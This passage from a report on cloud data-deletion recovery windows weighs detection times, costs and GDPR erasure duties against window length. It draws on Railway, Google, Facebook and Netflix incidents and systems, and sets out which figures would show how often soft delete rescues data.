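- R is the time to act, from noticing until the provider accepts the restore command.
- W is the length of the window.

P(D + R < W) is the chance, for a deletion that the window covers, that someone notices and acts in time.

Suppose a company makes 100 mistaken deletions. Its recovery window covers 60 of them, and in 45 of those cases someone notices and acts in time. Then c is 0.6, P(D + R < W) is 0.75, and 45 of the 100 deletions can be reversed using the window. A longer window could add at most 15 more. The other 40, such as tables dropped inside a running database, need a backup regardless of the window's length.

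A provider can raise c through software design. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code, especially bulk jobs, without knowing the existing code well. It therefore advises building soft delete into the storage service, where new code can't easily bypass it.

The formula counts a restore as a success even if only part of the resource works afterwards. *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted"*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a project that a Google customer accidentally deleted in June 2026 and restored a few hours later. Google listed the project as active again, and its running programs still worked. But Cloud Run, the service that ran them, rejected new versions in one European region with the error "Project has been deleted".

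### Four documented detection times

Four of the deletions in earlier sections have a known time to detection, or at least to the customer's request for help. The table shows which of them would have fallen inside recovery windows of four different lengths, assuming that a window had covered each deletion and that the customer could send the restore command as soon as they noticed.

| Deletion | Time until someone noticed or asked for help | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
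|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's database files | A second or two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| docrocket-mad's schema | About 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gcerdas16's project | 5 to 8 days | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Arine's storage bucket | About two weeks | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No recovery window restored what was lost in any of the four incidents. The first two happened inside servers that still existed, so detecting them within seconds or minutes made no difference. Arine was within the project's 30-day window, but restoring the project didn't bring back the bucket.

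These cases illustrate the rule, but we can't use them to make estimates. The table includes them because someone recorded the timing, and a customer who restores a project within an hour has little reason to write about it on a forum.

### The customer who asked too late

gcerdas16, a Railway customer, ran an online shop for a client. The project contained the shop's software and a PostgreSQL database with about 88 products, their images, customer details and the order history. At some point between 7 and 10 May 2026, the customer deleted the project by accident.

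They asked for help around 15 May, three to six days after the 48-hour window had closed. They were on Railway's Pro plan and asked whether Railway's internal backups still held the database. A Railway employee checked and replied that the project's resources were no longer in the company's systems. The employee suggested protections for future databases and offered to help set them up on a replacement project.

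The customer described the date range as their best recollection, so they probably didn't realise at the time that they had deleted the wrong thing. A seven-day window might have saved the shop, depending on which of those days the deletion happened. A 30-day window would have left them at least three weeks to spare.

Another Railway customer, shkumbin, waited longer. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, they asked to recover a backend and database that had been gone for about two and a half months. They believed the deletion was an accident and said they had contacted support as soon as they realised. They also mentioned asking about recovery around 28 April, so they may have noticed the loss sooner, but even two and a half months would fit inside a 90-day window.

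Railway's support bot told shkumbin that the company reserves its platform-level recovery tools for its own catastrophic failures, not customer deletions, and makes no one-time exceptions. This policy is hard to reconcile with the PocketOS case, where the deletion also came through the customer's account. A Railway employee then confirmed to shkumbin that the company couldn't restore a deleted project outside the two-day window.

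### Time to act

R is often a few minutes, because the customer only has to find the resource and send a command. It is longer when the customer needs someone else's permission or help, and at PocketOS it was more than 30 hours.

Discovering a deletion late can also slow the recovery. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration*, its instructions for staff who recover customers' projects, describes two methods. Staff who hear of a deletion within eight hours can recover the data from a copy of the live database that GitLab deliberately keeps eight hours behind. After that, they need a point-in-time restore from a full backup, for which GitLab allows up to eight hours. GitLab lists a retention period of 14 days.

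People also need time to find out what caused the deletion. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, aqlong lost the same live Railway project twice in one day. Railway restored it that morning, but it disappeared again at about 10:20. A clean-up routine in aqlong's test system deleted any project missing from its list, and it shared an API token with the live system. Before restoring anything, aqlong needed to turn off the routine or change the token.

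### How soon do people notice?

People usually cite 60 days, a figure from the "Data Integrity" chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google writes that, in its experience, most "account hijacking and data integrity issues" come to light within 60 days, so the case for keeping soft-deleted data longer "may not be strong". It lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices.

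This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A majority could mean 55% or 95%, and Google doesn't say how many issues came to light within 7 or 30 days, a figure that would be more useful for choosing a window. The figure also covers hijacked accounts and corrupted data as well as deletions. Many of the people affected were probably Gmail or Drive users, who might take weeks to look for an old email, while a company whose website stops working should notice much sooner.

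The same chapter describes a study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google. The most common user-visible losses involved deleted data or broken links between records, both caused by software bugs. In the hardest cases, low-level deletion or corruption was discovered weeks to months after Google released the bug. Some records may have been lost for less time than that, because a bug can delete some on its first day and others a month later. A 60-day window might therefore recover the recent losses but not the earliest.

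Google's figure is about ten years old. Cloud providers could publish better ones, since they know when each customer deleted something and when that customer restored it or asked for it back. Even a count of restores by days since deletion would show how many people need more than 48 hours.

### Deletions that break nothing visible

When a website is deleted, customers complain, so its owners soon find out. If nothing stops working, the loss goes unnoticed until someone next needs the data, which is why Arine's team took two weeks to notice that its pictures were gone.

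As a rough calculation, suppose someone opens a set of files at regular intervals, they are deleted at a random point between two uses, and restoring them takes a day. The chance of recovering them is the length of the recovery window minus one day, divided by the interval between uses, up to a maximum of 100%.

| How often someone uses the data | 2-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
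|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 14% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 3% | 20% | 97% | 100% |
| Every quarter | 1% | 7% | 32% | 98% |
| Every year | Under 1% | 2% | 8% | 24% |

A seven-day window works well for a file that people open every week, but it is close to useless for quarterly accounts. For yearly tax records, even 90 days would usually be too short. Those records need a separate backup kept for more than a year, because few companies would want to keep everything they delete for that long.

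Small deletions are also hard to spot. In May 2026, a clean-up script at HoneyChat, a chatbot service with about 300 daily users, deleted about ten real accounts whose numbers fell within a range meant for test accounts. HoneyChat's *We Deleted 10 Real Users with a Test-Cleanup Script* calls recovery from backup effectively impossible. The service would have looked normal to the other users. When data is lost slowly, for example through a bug that removes ten rows a minute for weeks, some of it may already be outside the recovery window by the time someone notices.

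Automatic checks can find such losses before a person does. Google runs validators, programs that look for inconsistent records. Drive's validator checks that the files match the folder listings. Gmail's developers rely on daily validators to catch inconsistencies within 24 hours. But the largest one is too big to run in a day, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one each day. A full pass takes up to two weeks, so a seven-day recovery window could close before the check reached the damage.

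Google's validators use a significant share of Gmail's computing power, and most small companies couldn't build anything like them. A nightly count of the rows in each important table, or a comparison of today's list of projects and buckets with yesterday's, would be much easier to build and use far less computing power. Such a check would have flagged gcerdas16's missing project the next morning, with at least a day of the recovery window left.

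### Why notices matter as much as length

In the formula, cutting detection time by five days helps as much as adding five days to the window. A notice can shorten detection time at almost no cost, and it works for archives as well as websites because nobody has to open the data to discover the loss. If an administrator reads a useful email on the day of the deletion, even 48 hours may be enough.

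But the email has to include something the reader doesn't already know, such as the fact that the project contained a PostgreSQL database and had served visitors an hour earlier. It should also go to a second person and give the date of permanent deletion, with a reminder shortly before that date.

In *Delays when deleting data*, Nelson argues for combining a delay with determined efforts to contact the user. Nelson's account had disappeared from Goodreads, a website for readers, possibly because someone had hijacked it and then deleted it to hide their tracks. Nelson would have noticed within 30 days, the time Facebook gives people to cancel a deletion. This explanation is only a guess, but Google reports that hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using an account for spam. A notice sent only to the hijacked account might not reach its owner, so the delay is still necessary.

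A recovery window still needs to be reasonably long even when notices are sent. If someone deletes a project at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the office opens. The email notice may sit unread the whole time.

### What extra days cost

The cost of a recovery window depends on how much data a company deletes each day, not how much it stores. If it deletes 100 GB a day, a seven-day window holds 700 GB once full, and a 30-day window holds 3,000 GB. The prices assumed here for illustration are $0.02 per gigabyte per month for ordinary file storage and $0.10 for faster disks.

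| Window | Deleted data held | Monthly cost at $0.02 | Monthly cost at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 200 GB | $4 | $20 |
| 7 days | 700 GB | $14 | $70 |
| 30 days | 3,000 GB | $60 | $300 |
| 90 days | 9,000 GB | $180 | $900 |

At the lower price, extending the window from 7 to 30 days costs an extra $46 a month, or $552 a year. If losing its orders would cost the company $50,000, the longer window pays for itself if it prevents one such loss about every 90 years. At the higher price, it has to prevent one about every 18 years, which still looks like a good bargain for live data.

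A company that creates and deletes a 5 TB test database every night, however, would be storing 150 TB of deleted data with a 30-day window. That would cost $3,000 a month even at the lower price, and almost none of the data would be worth restoring. It should have a window of a day or two, or none at all. Google also mentions short-lived data as a reason to choose a shorter delay.

For most data that a business relies on, 30 days is a sensible default. It is longer than a two-week holiday, and it gives people time to notice most losses in data they use monthly. Whole accounts and projects should have 60 to 90 days, because losing one is so damaging. Seven days is tolerable if someone reliably reads the notices, but two days is too short for anything important.

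### The right to erasure

A long window can conflict with privacy law. Suppose a former customer asks a shop to erase her personal data, and the shop deletes her records from a system with a 30-day window. The records are hidden but still exist, so the shop may not have done what she asked.

In the EU, the length of a recovery window depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs for a legal claim or must keep by law.

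Article 12 of the *Regulation* gives the organisation one month from receiving the request to tell the person what action it has taken. The organisation can extend this by two months where necessary, given the complexity and number of requests. Neither article specifies how many days may pass before the last copy is gone.

ICO's *Right to erasure*, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on the UK version of the GDPR, says the reply to an erasure request should tell the person whether the organisation has erased the data. A 30-day recovery window can end slightly after that reply is due. If the request arrives and the window starts on 31 January, the reply is normally due on the last day of February, but the window closes on 1 or 2 March.

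### What regulators say about backups

When an organisation erases a person's data, the ICO requires it to take steps to erase the data from backups as well as live systems. But the ICO accepts that a backup may have to remain until the next one overwrites it. In the meantime, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means keeping it only until the backup's scheduled replacement and not using it for anything else. It must also be absolutely clear with the person about what happens to the backup data.

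Poland's regulator seems stricter. *Data deletion from backups*, an account of the regulator's November 2025 bulletin by the consultancy ODO 24, says organisations must also delete the data from backups and should choose backup systems that let them do so. A retention lock would prevent that deletion.

EU regulators haven't agreed on how many days an organisation may take to erase data from backups. *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's data protection regulators sit, covers an investigation in which 32 authorities received answers from 764 organisations. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for them. The board acknowledges that changing a backup isn't always advisable, since its integrity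 matters after an attack. It also suggests that it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

### Can a recovery window be lawful?

Article 32 of the GDPR requires adequate security, and datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, suggests that backups can therefore count as a legal obligation. This is a reasonable argument for having backups, but a poor one for keeping a particular person's data in them indefinitely, because a company can meet its security duty with backups that expire after a month.

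Nelson replies that "undue delay" leaves room for a safety net, but doesn't claim to know the legal details. The wording does forbid only undue delay, and protecting people from a fraudulent request is a good reason to wait. However, Article 12 lets an organisation ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. Once it has checked the requester's identity, waiting a further 30 days is harder to justify.

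Keeping a soft-deleted record is also harder to justify than keeping a backup. The ICO tolerates old backups when an organisation can't overwrite them immediately, but an organisation can usually purge a soft-deleted record with one command. Older ICO guidance, reported by Out-Law News, let an organisation treat data as "beyond use" only if it committed to deleting the data permanently when this became possible, which for a soft-deleted record is straight away.

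The EDPB describes one organisation's system, which works much like a recovery window, as "interesting". When a retention period ends, a tool moves a person's data to a separate system that employees can't open, and permanently erases it a month later. The comment isn't formal approval, and the process starts on a set date rather than at a person's request, but the board evidently doesn't regard every month-long delay as a breach.

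The safest approach is to treat erasure requests separately from ordinary deletions. The shop can keep its 30-day window for databases and projects, but purge a former customer's records within a few days of confirming her identity. It shouldn't promise her that every copy will be gone by then, because its backups last longer and its provider may hold residual copies. Google's contract, for example, allows up to 180 days for deletion.

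The shop also needs a list of its erasures, since restoring a backup can bring a person's data back. If it erases a customer's records on 10 June and then restores a backup from 1 June, her records will be in the database again. The EDPB says organisations should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. Each entry can be just a customer number and a date, but the shop has to store the list outside the database, or the restore will overwrite it.

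## How often do recovery windows rescue data without making the news?

In most of the incidents described so far, no recovery window brought the data back. These incidents are weak evidence of how well windows work in general, because people rarely write about a deletion they undid in five minutes. If an engineer restores a database that quickly, probably no customers complain and there is nothing to explain to them. GitLab published its postmortem after its website had been down for most of a day, and PocketOS's founder published his account while his customers' bookings were still missing.

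A hypothetical example shows how much this selection bias can matter. Suppose people make 1,000 mistaken deletions and a recovery window reverses 900 of them, a success rate of 90%. Suppose also that one in 300 of the people who recovered their data writes about it publicly, compared with one in five of those who didn't. A reader would find three successes and 20 failures, and might conclude that recovery windows work only 13% of the time.

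Some failures also go unreported. A company that deletes an old archive and never looks for it won't report the loss, and a small business may give up after one refusal from support. Better evidence has to come from organisations that record their own mistakes and recoveries.

### Facebook's restoration logs

The most detailed evidence comes from Facebook. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that handles deletions across Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's dating service. Deleting a photo also means deleting its comments, likes and tags, which may be in several databases. With DELF, developers have to specify what happens to each type of link between records. A "deep" link deletes the record at the other end too, while a "shallow" one deletes only the link. The link from a photo to the person who posted it has to be shallow, or deleting one photo would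 delete that person's account.

To find out how often developers get this wrong, the researchers collected all 327 code changes, by 129 developers, that added such an instruction between 24 and 27 June 2019. An experienced privacy engineer reviewed them all and discussed the doubtful ones with the people who had written or approved them. Of the 334 instructions, 326 (97.6%) were correct. Five of the eight mistakes would have deleted data that should have been kept, and the other three would have kept data that should have been deleted. The researchers estimated that Facebook's developers were adding about two wrong instructions a day.

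DELF can catch many of these mistakes before they do harm. For instance, if the photos are always older than the links pointing to them, the links should probably be shallow. In a test, such checks identified the right instruction for about three-quarters of 4,000 types of link, and were right 95% of the time when they gave a clear answer. But they can't help when a program asks DELF to delete the wrong thing.

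For those cases, DELF copies everything it deletes into a restoration log. Facebook encrypts each entry, and discards both the entry and its key after 90 days. To reverse a deletion, DELF works through the log backwards. It restores an account's photos and phone number before the account itself, so nobody sees a half-restored account. A restoration can still fail, for example if someone else has started using the phone number. Facebook's engineers, not its users, decide when to restore something from the log.

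Before this, recovery could be much harder. In July 2018, Facebook discovered a bug that had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. Each video consisted of dozens of records, and the backups didn't show which ones belonged together. The table compares that incident with three others in the study.

| What Facebook deleted by mistake | Time until someone noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of videos (2018) | 100 days | From backups, by more than ten teams in 70 days; some videos were lost |
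| About 100 million records of users' devices (April 2019) | Same day | From the log, with two engineers, in 12 hours |
| About 17,000 Instagram photos (October 2019) | Up to 10 days | From the log, with two engineers, in about 10 days |
| Videos, number not given | 2 years | Too late for the log |

A developer accidentally deleted the devices while cleaning up invalid records. The clean-up program deleted a whole batch whenever it found one invalid device in it, which made it harder for people to log in. The Instagram photos disappeared because developers had reused a deep link for a new sharing feature. Anyone who shared a photo and then deleted the resulting conversation also deleted the original photo, even if it belonged to someone else. Some of the photos had tens of millions of likes and comments.

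Facebook used the log to recover from 21 incidents between February and December 2019. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also report a single "significant" data loss, the one that went unnoticed for two years. These counts don't give a meaningful success rate. The researchers selected the 21 incidents because engineers had used the log, so any in which nobody tried are missing. They also don't give the outcome of each incident or the number of smaller losses.

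The total number of deletions doesn't help either, because almost all of the roughly 12 billion that Facebook completed on 31 July 2019 alone were presumably intentional. The study does establish that Facebook used a log of deleted data to restore a great deal of it in one year, mostly without publicity. It cites a news story about the 2018 loss, but none about the two recoveries in 2019.

### Netflix's 30-day journal

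Arvind and Liu's *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix* describes a similar system, which removes data Netflix no longer needs, such as records left by test accounts and former customers. The system searches backup copies for data to delete, checks the list against recent changes and deletes slowly enough not to disrupt the live service. It also copies everything it deletes to a journal, which Netflix keeps for 30 days in cheap storage. Arvind says that problems usually show up within a week and that the remaining time is a buffer. This is a useful estimate from an engineer, but she gives no figures to support it.

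If a team at Netflix is missing records it had yesterday, engineers first look for them in the journal. If the records are there, the deletion system removed them, and the engineers can use the time of the deletion to find everything else the same bug deleted. Then they write the data back. In databases that keep the version with the latest timestamp, they date each restored record one millisecond after its original timestamp so that it doesn't replace anything written since.

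Neither speaker says how often Netflix has done this. According to InfoQ's *Netflix Tackles Data Deletion at Scale with Centralized Platform Architecture*, the system has had "zero data loss incidents". That could mean that the system never deleted anything by mistake, or that Netflix reversed every mistake in time, and only the second would be evidence that the journal works.

InfoQ also reports that Netflix has deleted 76.8 billion rows, but Liu said only that it had identified that many for deletion. Liu's version is almost certainly right, because InfoQ reports a little over 3 million deletions a day, and deleting 76.8 billion rows at 3 million a day would take 70 years.

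### Google's layers of defence

In its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google recommends three layers of defence against data loss: soft delete, backups and regular checks for missing or damaged data. Each layer handles losses that got past the one before. For ordinary users, a trash folder is the main protection against their own mistakes. Soft delete keeps what they empty from the trash and also protects them from developers' mistakes.

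Google says soft delete has proved effective, citing mainly the support work it saves. Support staff for its most popular productivity apps have a tool for restoring items after a user has emptied the trash, and Google says the burden on support would be "untenable" without it. That implies a great many unpublicized restores, although Google gives no figure. Google adds in a footnote that soft delete protected users of Blobstore, one of its internal storage services, from much worse losses "on multiple occasions".

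Google found that keeping a history of changes helped with some corrupted data but not with most accidental deletions, partly because some products delete an item's history along with the item.

The book's two long case studies are both about tape backups. One covers the Gmail loss of 2011. The other covers a Google Music loss that began in February 2012, when the service started using a redesigned program to erase tracks that users had deleted. The program also removed about 600,000 tracks that it should have kept, affecting 21,000 users. Google found out a month later, after a user complained that some songs wouldn't play.

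Engineers located 436,223 of the tracks on tape and recalled more than 5,000 tapes by truck. Users had those tracks back a week after the complaint. The program had removed the other 161,000 or so before Google could back them up. Most of these were shop-bought or promotional tracks, so Google restored them from the shop's copies. It had users' computers upload the rest again. Soft delete probably couldn't have helped, because the bug was in the program that did the final erasing.

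Google gives the tape recoveries several pages but mentions the Blobstore rescues only in a footnote. The third layer also had a quiet success in 2013, when Google Drive's automatic checks found and repaired a fault that could have made users' files disappear. The engineers were able to wait until Monday to fix the cause.

### What support requests can show

The requests that led to Railway's 48-hour project window suggest that mistaken deletions are common. Railway quotes one from a customer whose teammate had deleted a project, but doesn't say how many it received or how many people have used the window since. Customers who can undo a deletion with a click don't need to write to support, so a window that works well should reduce the public evidence of mistaken deletions.

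Atlassian regularly restored data for customers who had deleted their own, according to a company statement quoted in DoltHub's *A Really Bad Day at Atlassian* (2022). It used backups, so these restores aren't evidence for recovery windows, but they suggest that most such mistakes never reach the news. Few of the restores seem to have involved whole sites, since Atlassian (2022) says in its review of the 2022 outage that it had previously used its restoration process for a small number of sites.

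However, Atlassian tells customers elsewhere that it does not use its backups to reverse destructive changes they made themselves, including deleting issues, projects and sites. This may describe what customers are entitled to, while support staff sometimes do more, or the policy may have changed. Customers are safer assuming the stricter policy applies and keeping a separate backup.

People mostly report successful restores on public forums when something else has gone wrong. Arine, aqlong and the customer with the Cloud Run errors all got a project back, and each wrote about it because of a further problem. Without those problems, there would probably be no record of their restores.

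Many other threads end before the outcome is known. In June 2026, a user reported deleting a live project from the command line while clearing out empty duplicates (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The project held the data of an app used by online shops. Railway replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. It had extended the window to API deletions in late April, but that change was for volumes and may not have covered whole projects. Railway's storage team went to check whether the underlying data still existed, and the thread closed without showing what they found.

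In *Restore a deleted cloud storage bucket*, Alex (2022) asked for help in January after a small startup deleted all its image files. A Google support employee offered to try to restore them, but warned that each customer could have only one restoration and that it might not work. The attempt also needed several levels of approval, and Alex had to recreate the bucket with the same name, region and permissions, and turn on protection against future deletions. The thread doesn't show whether the images came back. But Google should know how many restorations it attempted, because it would have had to record which customers had used theirs to enforce the limit.

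### Which figures would give a rescue rate?

The evidence from Facebook and Google makes it very likely that soft delete rescues data far more often than the famous incidents suggest, but it isn't enough to estimate how often. Both companies were mainly describing systems run by their own engineers, who can search logs and restore millions of records at once. A small company that has a 48-hour recovery window and hasn't read the notification email may do much worse.

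To calculate a rate, someone would need four figures for the same service over the same period.

| Figure | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | The provider, in its logs | Most are intentional |
| Restores requested | The provider, in its logs and support records | Some people restore things only to test the feature or copy a file |
| Restores completed | The provider, though only the customer knows whether everything works again | A restored project can still be missing data |
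| Requests made too late | The provider's support staff | Customers who read the policy may not bother to ask |

The most useful rate would be completed restores divided by all restore requests, including those made too late. Suppose a provider handles 50,000 deletions in a year and customers ask to reverse 1,200 of them. Of those requests, 1,000 succeed, 50 fail and 150 come after the window has closed. The rescue rate is 1,000 out of 1,200, or 83%. Dividing by all 50,000 deletions would give 2%, which would greatly understate how useful the feature is.

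Even 83% would be too high if the provider counted only deletions that the window covers. Suppose another 300 customers asked for help after dropping a table or wiping a volume, which the window doesn't cover. Including them would lower the rate to 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%. Publishing both figures would show whether the provider should lengthen the window or extend it to more kinds of deletion. Neither figure would include losses that nobody noticed.

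Providers could publish these figures without identifying customers, ideally with a separate rate for each product, since an average might hide a window that works for websites but not for archives. Customers could also record each mistaken deletion, even one that took only five minutes to fix, noting when it happened, when someone noticed and what brought the data back.
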